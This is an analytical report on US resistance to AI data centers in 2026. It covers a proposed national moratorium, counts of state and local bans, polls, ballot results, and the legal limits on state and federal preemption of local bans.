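The bill tries to prevent this with an export ban. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment meant for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover AI product approval, worker protection and wealth sharing, so probably no country would qualify, and the ban would apply to Britain and Japan as well as China. It could slow construction abroad, because most AI data centers depend on American chip designs. But Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced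 chips, so the effect would depend on how far the department applied US rules to goods made overseas. China could also keep building with its own chips.

The bill's findings help Fetterman's case. They quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of slowing down, but both men made their support conditional on other countries doing the same, and the bill contains no such condition. Supporters can reply that existing American data centers would keep running, so the country would start the pause with its lead intact. The restriction on upgrades undermines that reply, because rivals could install faster chips while American sites could not.

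Food & Water Watch can answer Fetterman's point about China more easily than Sanders can, because its case is mostly about local harm. A household in Ohio pays the same capacity charge whether or not China builds more data centers. That doesn't refute Fetterman, but it shifts the dispute to how much of an increase in bills and strain on water supplies a lead in AI would justify, and who should pay. If the lead benefits the whole country, there is a good case for taxpayers or the companies to cover the cost instead of the customers of a few utilities.

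Building a planned campus in Canada instead of Virginia would reduce American water use and ease pressure on American electricity bills. It would reduce emissions only if the new site ran on cleaner power, and moving to a country with a dirtier grid would increase them. The argument for a national moratorium over state ones, that developers can build elsewhere, also applies between countries, but Congress can't legislate for other countries.

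On jobs, Mayo points to Jay, Maine, where the state's moratorium would have blocked redevelopment of an old paper mill that once employed more than 1,000 people. The proposed data center would have had about a tenth as many permanent workers, but Jay has no competing offer of 1,000 jobs. Construction workers would also lose work immediately under a national freeze.

Supporters reply that AI may destroy more jobs than data centers create. The December letter cites an AI executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Representative André Carson, a cosponsor of the House bill, said more cautiously in *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026) that data centers could both create good union jobs and eliminate jobs. But a freeze on construction would protect office workers only indirectly, because companies could keep replacing staff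 with AI that runs in existing data centers, while electricians and pipefitters lost work immediately.

### A pause or a ban

In December 2025, Food & Water Watch and its allies asked for a moratorium "until adequate regulations can be enacted". That describes a pause, since it assumes that adequate regulations are possible. Hauter took a harder position in March, when Food & Water Watch announced its report, saying that nobody had yet determined "if – not how" the industry could ever operate while sufficiently protecting people. Emily Wurth, the group's organizing director, said similarly in June that a national campaign would let people consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly.

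Hauter's position is consistent, because an honest review of whether an industry is safe has to allow for the conclusion that it isn't. But developers cannot plan for a pause that may never end, and Food and Water Watch has not explained what evidence would persuade it to accept new data centers. The title of its report, *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers*, suggests that the evidence would have to be very strong.

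Not all of its allies go that far. Third Act, a group that works on climate and democracy, wants time "to get it right", and GreenLatinos wants a halt until strong federal regulations are in place. Pallone would stop construction until there is a way to keep data centers from harming air and water or raising power bills, according to Food & Water Watch's *Representative Pallone*. All three would let building resume under the right rules. The Sanders bill, which Food & Water Watch is campaigning for, also sets terms for resuming, so it assumes an answer to the question Hauter left open.

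The bill would probably work like a ban for years. It has no end date, and although it provides for reports, it does not assign any agency to write the missing rules. According to Bommarito, local moratoriums must be temporary and tied to planning. Congress does not have to meet that standard, but a county that adopted the same terms would risk losing in court. AI Now also supports a national moratorium, but recommends one with a time limit.

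A local moratorium can lead to permanent standards or to a ban. WilmerHale expects many moratoriums to end once permanent standards are ready. Groton, Connecticut, started with a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500 square feet. A national pause with a fixed end date and a named agency responsible for the rules would allow either outcome. Without an end date and a responsible agency, construction would stay paused for as long as Congress failed to agree, even if nobody had decided that data centers were too dangerous to build.

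## How widespread the resistance is

Campaigners for a national moratorium and law firms that advise developers both describe nationwide opposition, often citing the same few numbers. Those numbers measure bills introduced, state laws enacted, local pauses and bans, poll responses, and projects stopped by opponents. By late 2026, the first four all showed strong opposition, but opponents had held up much less construction than those four might suggest.

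### Bills and laws

State legislators have largely stopped trying to attract data centers with new tax breaks. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard 2026), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, reports that about 98 of 308 bills (32%) from the several years up to the summer of 2025 would have created or raised incentives. In the 2026 legislatures, about 54 of 473 bills did (11%). Almost 90% of the 2026 bills were meant to limit or investigate the problems data centers cause, or at least reflected less enthusiasm for the centers.

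The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the change, because Bernard tracks these bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, and the two sets of bills cover different lengths of time. If anything, the percentages understate the change, because some of the newer incentives would reward developers for reducing harm, for example by capturing waste heat.

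Only about a tenth of the newer measures had taken effect by the end of July 2026. Of the 47 that states had enacted or adopted as resolutions, 16 imposed new rules on data centers, nine cut existing incentives, and 12 required studies or data collection. Two increased incentives, both in April 2025. In *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), the law firm McGuireWoods counted more than 40 new data center laws in 2025. The two counts overlap, but they suggest that the content of new laws has changed much more than their number.

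Counts of states with moratorium bills in 2026 range from six to 15. In June, Fortune (2026) put the number at about a dozen. *Q1 2026* (2026), a report by the research group Data Center Watch, found statewide proposals in 14 states in the first three months of the year. McGuireWoods found bills in at least 15 by August. The counts differ partly because of their dates, but more because of their definitions.

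The government-relations firm Stateside also counted 14 in *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026), and named ten states. Bills in Virginia, Georgia, South Dakota and Wisconsin had already failed, and Maine's governor had vetoed another. The Kansas bill covered only counties short of water, and Missouri's would have restricted where hyperscale data centers could go without pausing them. Of the ten, only Oklahoma, New York and Michigan were still considering statewide pauses. A count of live statewide bills could therefore be less than half the number of related bills introduced during the year.

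Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that, as of February, the research firm Sightline had tracked more than ten new state moratorium proposals in a month. This figure counts proposals rather than states, and one state can have several.

Tallies of bills also miss what governors do without legislatures. No state has enacted a statewide moratorium by statute, yet New York, Texas and Oregon are holding up some state approvals. Texas began an audit of its grid connection queue on August 3 and froze permits from its environmental agency on September 21, as Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) describe in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Oregon had already frozen the use of state land, and on October 9 it expanded the freeze to cover air and water discharge permits. That freeze runs until July 2027.

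### Local moratoriums and bans

By October 7, 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). This is the newest and highest national count, and it amounts to a little over 1% of the country's roughly 38,700 counties, cities, towns and townships. Most of the rest will never attract a hyperscale data center, so the share must be much higher among places where developers want to build.

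Earlier counts vary too much to form a single trend. Bommarito identified 222 communities in 30 states by the end of April, but that total includes pauses on solar, wind and battery projects. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 data center bans and moratoriums at the end of June. That count starts in 2023, although local governments adopted the vast majority of them in 2026. In August McGuireWoods reported "more than 100" bans or restrictions, which was true but far too low to be useful. A May count of 54 local moratoriums must also have been incomplete or narrowly defined, since Bommarito had found 58 in Georgia and Michigan alone by April.

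A running total may include pauses that have ended, such as Hill County's moratorium and Imperial County's first freeze. Extensions can also inflate the total if a tracker counts them separately. On November 9, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium until June 30, 2027, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

Some totals also include measures that don't block data centers. Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums and bans "passed or proposed" in California since June. A resolution may only express an opinion. In August, for example, Jefferson, Texas, unanimously passed one that opposed data centers and called for more study of their effects.

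The measures that do stop applications vary greatly in length. In October, the Memphis council voted 7–5 to adopt a 135-day pause after splitting 6–6 on an 18-month one. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because its water supply is limited, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Each counts as one measure in a national total, though a five-year pause is nearly a ban for a developer who needs to open in 2028.

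Independence County and several other places that acted in 2026 had no specific project to stop. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. Boise approved a moratorium on November 10 with no pending applications for what the mayor called "mega data centers". Acting this early is safer in court, as in Seattle, but it also means the number of moratoriums can grow quickly without delaying any planned construction.

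### What the polls asked

Gallup found in March 2026 that about seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. McGuireWoods gave the same 70% in August but attributed it only to "recent polls", with no pollster, date or sample size. In a late 2025 Ipsos survey, cited by Tom's Hardware in *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026), nearly half of Americans opposed a new data center. Opposition may well have grown between the Ipsos and Gallup polls, but they asked separate questions, so comparing them cannot establish by how much.

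Gallup asked about data centers in people's own area. Someone can oppose a data center near home and still want the country to build many, as people often do with airports and prisons. The 70% is therefore good evidence that a town council will face angry residents, but weaker evidence of support for a national moratorium.

In October, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to a Bowling Green State University poll reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). But Ohio is not typical. It has more than 200 data centers, and it was in the middle of a Senate race that month. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won, called his opponent "the face of data centers" during the race.

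Data Center Watch counted 142 opposition groups in the spring of 2025, 396 by the end of that year and 833 by the end of March 2026. Three months later it had found only ten more. Either organizing slowed sharply, or the jump early in the year came partly from a more thorough search. The groups were in every state except Hawaii. TechSpot reported in *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) that a petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, though people can sign an online petition without living near the project.

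The opposition is also unusually bipartisan. Barkin and colleagues examined the 20 major-party nominees for governor in ten states where developers plan a lot of new capacity. Nine wanted to pause new construction and the other 11 wanted to set conditions, with about the same split in each party. However, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently affects who wins.

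### The votes of June and November

Votes on local ballot measures are harder to dismiss than polls because many of them change the law. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved Measure NDC, a permanent data center ban that the city had put on the ballot, with 88% of the vote. As of early April, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a page on the election website Ballotpedia, listed only five measures for the whole year, in four states. By November, Ballotpedia's count for the year had reached at least 50 in 13 states.

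On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures about data centers and favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven.

| What voters did on November 3 | Measures | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Yes |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 | Yes |
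| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Yes |
| Approved rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Yes |
| Rejected a rezoning, a new permitted use or terms for a developer | 6 | Yes |
| Opposed data centers in an advisory question | 9 | No |
| Rejected an extra review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Yes |

Of the 40 results against data centers, 31 were binding, and 20 of those banned or paused at least some construction. All three moratoriums were in Maine, where towns imposed six-month pauses after the governor had refused to impose one statewide. The only result that did not go against data centers was in Harwood. It is weak evidence of support for them, because voters there were declining to add a review step for industrial projects in general.

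The line between a full and a partial ban is not always clear. Trapnell listed five Ohio communities that approved "outright bans", while Bonatesta counted three full bans in the state and classed those with narrow exceptions as partial. Several of Ohio's partial bans, including Trenton's, apply only above 25 MW, so they would stop the 300 MW campus but not a 20 MW site.

Including the six earlier votes, data centers lost 46 of 47 contests in 2026. They might not lose as often elsewhere, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when residents collect enough signatures or a council decides to ask voters, and both are more likely where a project has already caused a fight. The count excludes Joplin, Missouri, where opponents gathered about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, and Independence, Missouri, where a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives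 for a data center. It includes Wilmington, Ohio, four times because voters there rejected the rezoning of four pieces of land.

A statewide vote would have been a better test of how widespread the resistance is. An Ohio campaign wanted to amend the state constitution to ban data centers above 25 MW, but it needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1, and Stateside thought it was unlikely to get them.

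Still, the results are too lopsided for self-selection to explain entirely. Organized opponents often force a vote and then lose it, but here they almost never lost. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have allowed or supported them, including five advisory questions in Illinois, so the wording of the questions does not explain the results either.

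Three more votes were due in December. Clarksville, Arkansas, had two on bonds for data centers, and Mandan, North Dakota, had one on a ban.

### The $64 billion claim

In August 2026, McGuireWoods wrote that more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, "blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion in projects". Data Center Watch had published the $64 billion estimate in the spring of 2025 (Route Fifty, *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide*, 2025), before most of those restrictions existed, and the estimate did not come from a study of local bans.

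The estimate covered 2023 to early 2025. Only $18 billion of it was for blocked projects, and the other $46 billion was for delayed ones, according to Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy. Data Center Watch compiled the report using large language models and human analysts. It did not attribute every cancellation or suspension directly to opposition. A developer might face protests and also lose its financing or its place in the queue for power, and the total does not separate these causes.

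Data Center Watch has since published much larger figures. S&P Global reported Data Center Watch's estimate for the second quarter of 2025, and The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gave the total for all of 2025.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | Not given | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $100 billion |
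| All of 2025 | Not given | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The $64 billion figure is lower than what Data Center Watch now reports. The totals should not be added together, because the periods overlap and a project could be delayed more than once. The reported dollar value fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the number of local moratoriums kept rising.

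News reports have made the figures sound more final than they are. Tom's Hardware wrote that the 75 projects in early 2026 had been "successfully blocked", but that total also included delayed projects. A three-month delay adds as much to the dollar value as a cancellation, even though it may cost the developer only a small part of the investment.

Delays are also common without any opposition. More than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late, Axios reported, and as of February 2026 Sightline's database listed only nine canceled projects. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the widely repeated claim that half of the capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation to a Bloomberg story about a shortage of electrical equipment and parts from China, not about local opposition.

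### Compared with what is being built

SemiAnalysis checked whether local moratoriums would block approvals that planned data centers still needed. About 21 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity was in areas with moratoriums, but only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW, were likely to be delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The delayed capacity was equal to about 6% of the roughly 38 GW that the firm expected to open in 2027.

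An earlier version of the audit, from September, put the delayed capacity at 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 GW. Barkin and colleagues explain that most of the exposed projects either already had legal protection or would not need the affected approval until the pause ended. This is consistent with how long the pauses typically last, which is about a year.

The proportion appears similar in dollars. Bommarito compared the $64 billion with announced data center investment of more than $1 trillion, so the share is at most about 6%. The match is partly a coincidence, because announced investments include projects that developers may never build.

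Construction has continued even in places with many local pauses. At least 24 local governments in Georgia had paused data centers by April 2026, yet Atlanta passed Northern Virginia in data center construction during the first half of the year, according to figures from the real estate company CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Vacancy in the main US markets fell to 1.4%, so companies were still taking nearly all the available space. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that 40 campuses worldwide due in 2027 had more than 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction.

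Both groups have a commercial interest in their findings. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells reports on political risk, which are worth more if the risk is high. SemiAnalysis sells a forecast of the build-out and has publicly defended it against people who think it is too optimistic. SemiAnalysis's method is better for measuring only the delays caused by local moratoriums, because it compares each project's schedule with the approval on hold. Data Center Watch's estimates include projects that failed for other reasons, such as a lost rezoning vote.

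But an audit of planned projects cannot include projects that developers never proposed. If a company rules out Boise because of the moratorium, the audit will show no delay. The company may build in another city at little extra cost, or it may have to accept a site that gets power two years later. Two of the companies interested in Seattle withdrew before the city adopted its pause, so an audit of moratoriums would probably miss them too.

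The effect on later projects could be much larger. About three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 biggest states was already under construction by November 2026, so new restrictions can do little to stop it. SemiAnalysis expects another 62.2 GW in 2028, most of which developers had not started building. Texas accounts for about 18 GW of the 2028 total, or close to 30%, which is nearly as much as the planned capacity in all areas with local moratoriums.

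The SemiAnalysis audit left out the freeze on Texas environmental permits, which Barkin and colleagues call the biggest risk to their forecast. The freeze also holds up developers who plan to generate their own power. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, aimed to finish its audit of large projects by December 10, 2026, but permitting will not resume automatically when that audit ends. If the freeze ended soon afterward, it would delay many projects by only a few months. If Texas waited for its legislature to write new rules, the freeze could last close to a year.

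## Whether states or Washington can override local bans

States can usually override local bans on data centers because cities and counties get their powers from state law. The federal government would need a statute that applies to the ban, and Congress has passed none that lets a company build a data center on private land despite a county ban.

States have used their power in opposite ways. West Virginia barred all local limits on data centers, citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, according to The Regulatory Review. Some other states let local governments decide but require them to process applications faster or limit their grounds for refusal. South Dakota's "Data Center Bill of Rights" confirms that local governments may regulate or block projects as they see fit, an approach Mayo called "the right model" in the Washington Examiner.

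### San Marcos bans data centers through zoning

On June 16, 2026, the city council of San Marcos, Texas, voted 4–3 to define data centers in its zoning code and ban them throughout the city. No company had proposed one inside the city limits, according to Ma (2026), in *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers*. But the council had already refused to annex land for a 200-acre development that residents feared would use more than 25 million gallons of groundwater a year.

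San Marcos is one of 352 home-rule cities in Texas, which can write their own zoning codes. Hill County did not have that power when it adopted its moratorium.

State Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican who leads the Senate's local government committee, promised to challenge the ban under two state laws. One is HB 2559, a 2025 law that limits moratoriums on certain kinds of development to 180 days. Bettencourt says it applies because the city has imposed a "de facto ban". Land use experts told Ma that it doesn't, because San Marcos changed its zoning instead of issuing a moratorium. If they are right, a Texas city could defend a permanent zoning ban on data centers more easily than a one-year moratorium.

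The other law is HB 2127, the 2023 "Death Star" law, which bars local rules that conflict with state law in fields such as labor, property and natural resources. Robert Paterson, who teaches land use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks courts could uphold the ban if it fits the city's long-range plan, but says HB 2127 makes the city's authority less certain. San Marcos has two decent defenses. Its zoning power comes from the state's Local Government Code, which is not among the fields HB 2127 lists. Also, nobody had proposed a data center in the city, so no developer has an obvious injury to sue over.

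Bettencourt also told Ma that no court had ever upheld a ban on any kind of development, but in 2014 New York's highest court upheld two towns' zoning bans on fracking for oil and gas. That ruling does not bind Texas judges.

In mid-August the San Marcos ban was still in place and some city officials were bracing for a lawsuit, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the ban since.

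Fear of a lawsuit alone has stopped other local governments from adopting moratoriums. Hays County, which surrounds San Marcos, dropped its proposal in February after one of its lawyers predicted that if it shut out data centers at 3:00, "we'd be sued by 4:00". Hood County withdrew its proposal after Bettencourt asked the state attorney general, Ken Paxton, whether counties may adopt moratoriums. The county was still waiting for an answer in August, when *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (Love, 2026) reported that Paxton's US Senate campaign had received at least $448,000 from data center executives and political committees. An earlier opinion from Paxton's office already made it hard for him to side with the county. *AC-0003* (Colmenero, 2023), which dealt with solar farms, concluded that a county cannot use its authority over roads or public health to halt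 other activity.

Some Texas cities have tried to achieve the effect of a ban without formally imposing one. Lockhart confined data centers to heavy industrial land, which exists in only two parts of the city. Kerrville requires developers to disclose their cooling systems and obtain approval for their water use. Developers can still apply in both cities, so a challenger would have to contest each condition separately.

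The legislature could settle the matter when it meets in January 2027. Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* argues that lawmakers should write clearer rules so that courts do not have to resolve the policy dispute. The legislature has overridden a popular local ban before. Voters in Denton banned fracking in November 2014, and about six months later the legislature took away cities' power to ban it.

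### Why states may not want to

Christian Britschgi doubts that state legislatures will override local bans on data centers as some have overridden local limits on housing. In *Federalism Will Save the Data Centers*, published in September 2026 by the libertarian magazine Reason, he compares data centers with housing, where neighbors press local officials hard to refuse new homes, while state lawmakers answer to a wider public and tend to favor growth. Housing advocates therefore moved decisions up to the state, and several legislatures have made it harder for cities to refuse backyard units or apartments on commercial land.

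The strategy works only if state politicians are friendlier to construction than local ones. Britschgi argues that this is no longer true of data centers, because governors who once courted them now restrict them. Texas fits his account. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott sat beside Google's chief executive and called the state the "epicenter of AI development", but by June he was campaigning against data centers "trying to build in our neighborhoods". Data centers lost 40 of 41 local contests on November 3, which has given legislators another reason not to help.

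Housing also has a large group of beneficiaries that data centers lack, since renters and first-time buyers across a state can see what they gain from more homes. A data center mostly benefits its owner, its users elsewhere and the county that taxes it.

Britschgi's argument has two weaknesses. First, a state can override a local moratorium without passing a new law. Pennsylvania and Virginia already prohibit local moratoriums, and Texas counties lack the authority to impose them, so opponents there would need the legislature to act. Second, politicians may change their minds again after an election. Sid Miller, the Republican agriculture commissioner of Texas, told Texas Public Radio that Abbott had turned against data centers to recover in the polls and "still wants them here."

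### When federal law displaces a local one

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and a county's ordinance counts as state law for this purpose. Courts recognize three kinds of preemption.

| Kind | When it applies | Example | A county moratorium on data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | Congress writes that certain state or local laws have no effect | The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars local rules that effectively prohibit phone service | No federal statute mentions one |
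| Field | Congress regulates a subject so fully that it leaves states no room | Nuclear safety | No federal scheme governs where data centers go |
| Conflict | Nobody can obey both laws, or the local one defeats what Congress set out to do | State claims demanding drug warnings that federal law did not let generic makers add | A developer can obey both by waiting, and no statute sets a goal that a pause defeats |

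States keep much of the control over what gets built even in nuclear power, which federal law covers thoroughly. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California halt new nuclear plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste, because the state's reasons were economic, not about radiation safety. In 2019 it upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining on private land. A county worried about noise, water and electricity bills should have an easier case, since Congress has passed no comparable law for data centers.

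An executive order can't fill the gap, because the president can tell federal agencies how to use the powers Congress gave them but cannot create new ones. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that authority. In 2008, it held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts obey an international court's judgment.

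### Existing federal powers

Suppose the 300 MW campus is planned for a county that has paused building permits for data centers on private land for a year, as state law allows.

**The Federal Power Act.** FERC could make it easier for the campus to get power. Commissioner LaCerte said in June that FERC would "not hesitate" to use its full authority over transmission if it had to, according to White & Case. That authority would not cover the building, so the county could still refuse the permit even if FERC ordered a transmission owner to connect the campus. The act does override state measures that interfere with wholesale prices, and the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program on that ground in 2016, but a halt on building permits does not set a price.

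**Federal land.** The moratorium would not stop a data center on a military base or on public land like the tract in Boulder City, but that would not help a developer with a contract on a farm. The federal government could buy or condemn the farm, but it would need authorization from Congress and money to pay for the land.

**Defense and emergency powers.** Congress wrote the Defense Production Act of 1950 to let presidents put military orders first in line at factories and pay for scarce supplies. The act could get transformers to a data center sooner, but it gives the president no power over zoning. Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, but such a declaration lets him use only powers that other statutes provide. One of them lets the energy secretary order temporary grid connections, which might help a finished data center but would not authorize building one.

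Opponents still take seriously the possibility that a president might use emergency authority to override local zoning and permitting. AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* asks Congress to state that the president cannot do so. A president might issue such an order anyway and leave the courts to decide, but few lenders would finance a billion-dollar building whose only permit was a disputed emergency order.

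Congress can attach conditions to grants, as it did in 1984 when it threatened to withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Supreme Court upheld that law, but it has also said that conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the grant, and leave states a real choice. Agencies cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorize.

The executive order on state AI laws that Trump signed in December 2025 comes closest to using money this way. It directs agencies to identify funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws". The order exempts data center laws from its section on federal legislation but not from its section on funding. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said a funding exemption would have been an "easy inclusion", according to The Regulatory Review.

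It would be hard to call a halt on building permits an AI law, especially if it also covers other computing. Chatham County's moratorium, for example, includes cryptocurrency mines. If an agency did withhold money, the state would lose it, but the county's moratorium would stay in force. The threat could work only if the state overruled the county to keep the money.

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. From this, courts have inferred the **dormant commerce clause**, which bars states from discriminating against out-of-state business or burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. A moratorium that treats a Texas developer and a local one alike does not discriminate. The burden argument is also hard to win, because the developer can serve the same customers from another county. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to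 a California law on pork that affected farms across the country. A county that exempted local companies, or allowed only data centers serving its own residents, would be much more vulnerable to a challenge.

WilmerHale expects developers to bring challenges under the Federal Power Act, the dormant commerce clause and federal preemption, but warns that the results will depend on the facts of each case and may come too late for projects already under way.

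Developers have also asked federal judges to strike down moratoriums for violating their constitutional rights. In August 2026 the developer DC Blox sued Nashville over a pause that blocked its site next to the city zoo, calling the pause a "targeted attack" that violated due process and equal protection, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026). Another developer sued Wixom, Michigan, around the same time. These claims are hard to win because courts usually require only a rational basis for zoning rules that affect businesses, and a strained water supply or power grid can provide one. The law firm Vorys told developers in an April alert, *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*, that many moratoriums might be vulnerable, and lawyers who wrote that alert now represent a company suing Urbana, Ohio.

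Such a suit can be worth filing even if the developer is likely to lose. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap News that suing costs a company relatively little but imposes a real cost on the local government that has to defend it. A small county may give in just to avoid that cost.

### The claim that Trump already has the tools

A week after the November elections, Overcash (2026), in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, argued that Trump "already has the legal tools" to override state moratoriums and only needs to use them, and fast. For that to be true, three premises must hold:

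1. A federal statute already in force reaches the construction of data centers on private land.
2. That statute gives the power to the president or a federal agency.
3. Using it would cancel the state or local restriction, not just add a federal approval.

The first premise is true only of parts of a project, such as its emissions and use of interstate transmission, not of the decision to put a data center on a particular farm. The second is mostly true of existing statutes, since FERC, the EPA and the Energy Department can all act without a new vote in Congress.

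The third premise is the weakest. Federal approval usually does not replace local approval, so a developer with every federal permit can still lack a building permit. ArentFox Schiff reached the same conclusion about federal policy in general, writing that it does not "override local plans or guarantee political acceptance". The firm advises data center investors, who would benefit if federal policy did override local plans.

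Overcash's claim is about state moratoriums and is more plausible for New York's than for a county's. New York is holding up permits from its environmental agency, including some from programs that states run under federal law. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, a state loses its say over a federal wetland permit if it does not act on a request for a water quality certificate within a year. The EPA can also take back a permit program that a state fails to run properly.

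These tools are limited, and neither would affect a town's zoning. New York could keep its say by denying the certificate before the year was up. Taking over a state's program is slow, and the state can fight it in court, so New York's pause may end first.

### What Congress could do

Congress could override local bans. Data centers serve customers across state lines, so Congress's power over interstate commerce almost certainly covers them. Congress cannot order county officials to issue permits, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot command state and local governments to carry out federal policy. It could instead declare that certain local bans have no effect, or give a federal agency the power to approve sites.

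The strongest model for overriding local bans is a 2005 law that gave FERC exclusive authority to approve liquefied natural gas terminals. A similar law for data centers would replace the county's decision with a federal one. The 1996 telecommunications law, which Britschgi cites as a precedent, is milder. It leaves the placement of cell towers largely to local governments but bars them from effectively prohibiting service. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission relied on that law to declare local moratoriums on telecommunications equipment unlawful nationwide, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2020. With a comparable statute, an agency could end hundreds of data center moratoriums in a single ruling.

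In May 2025 the House passed a measure that might have had much the same effect. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that restricted AI models or systems, and it defined a system to include any "hardware, tool, or utility" that used AI. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that this covered data centers. Its best evidence is the measure's exception for laws that streamline zoning and permitting, which would have had little purpose if the measure did not apply to construction. The National Conference of State Legislatures gave a similar warning at the time.

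The text did not mention data centers, however, and it exempted generally applicable laws, so a county could have defended a pause on all large industrial buildings. An analysis by Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, treats the question as more settled than it was. The group published the analysis during the election campaign and named Republican candidates in it. The courts never had to decide the question, because the Senate removed the measure 99 to 1.

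The administration then became more careful about local control. The December 2025 order called for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but not "otherwise lawful" state laws on data center infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth*. The exemption allows generally applicable permitting reforms, so the administration could still propose a federal deadline for all local building permits. Food & Water Watch, which strongly opposes the order, acknowledges in *Trump's Latest Attack on Communities Facing Data Centers* that the order does not outlaw moratoriums.

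Several bills in Congress, including the POWER Up Act, deal with data centers without overriding local bans. One from Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas would reduce federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power. WilmerHale reported that another, from Representative Robert Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, would require companies to sign community benefit agreements to qualify for federal data center tax credits. That requirement would strengthen a town's bargaining position.

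Goldwasser (2026) reported on November 25, in *San Diego cities push back on data centers*, that since the elections Trump has kept insisting that data centers be built in the United States while cities in San Diego County adopt bans and moratoriums. His administration does not appear to have tried to override any of these local measures. The permitting law he signed on December 3 does not displace county zoning.

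An override would be even harder to pass in the new Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, and many Republicans have promised to leave the decision to local governments. Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan, who voted for the House measure in 2025, told voters in his 2026 advertisements that "you should decide on data centers, not Washington".
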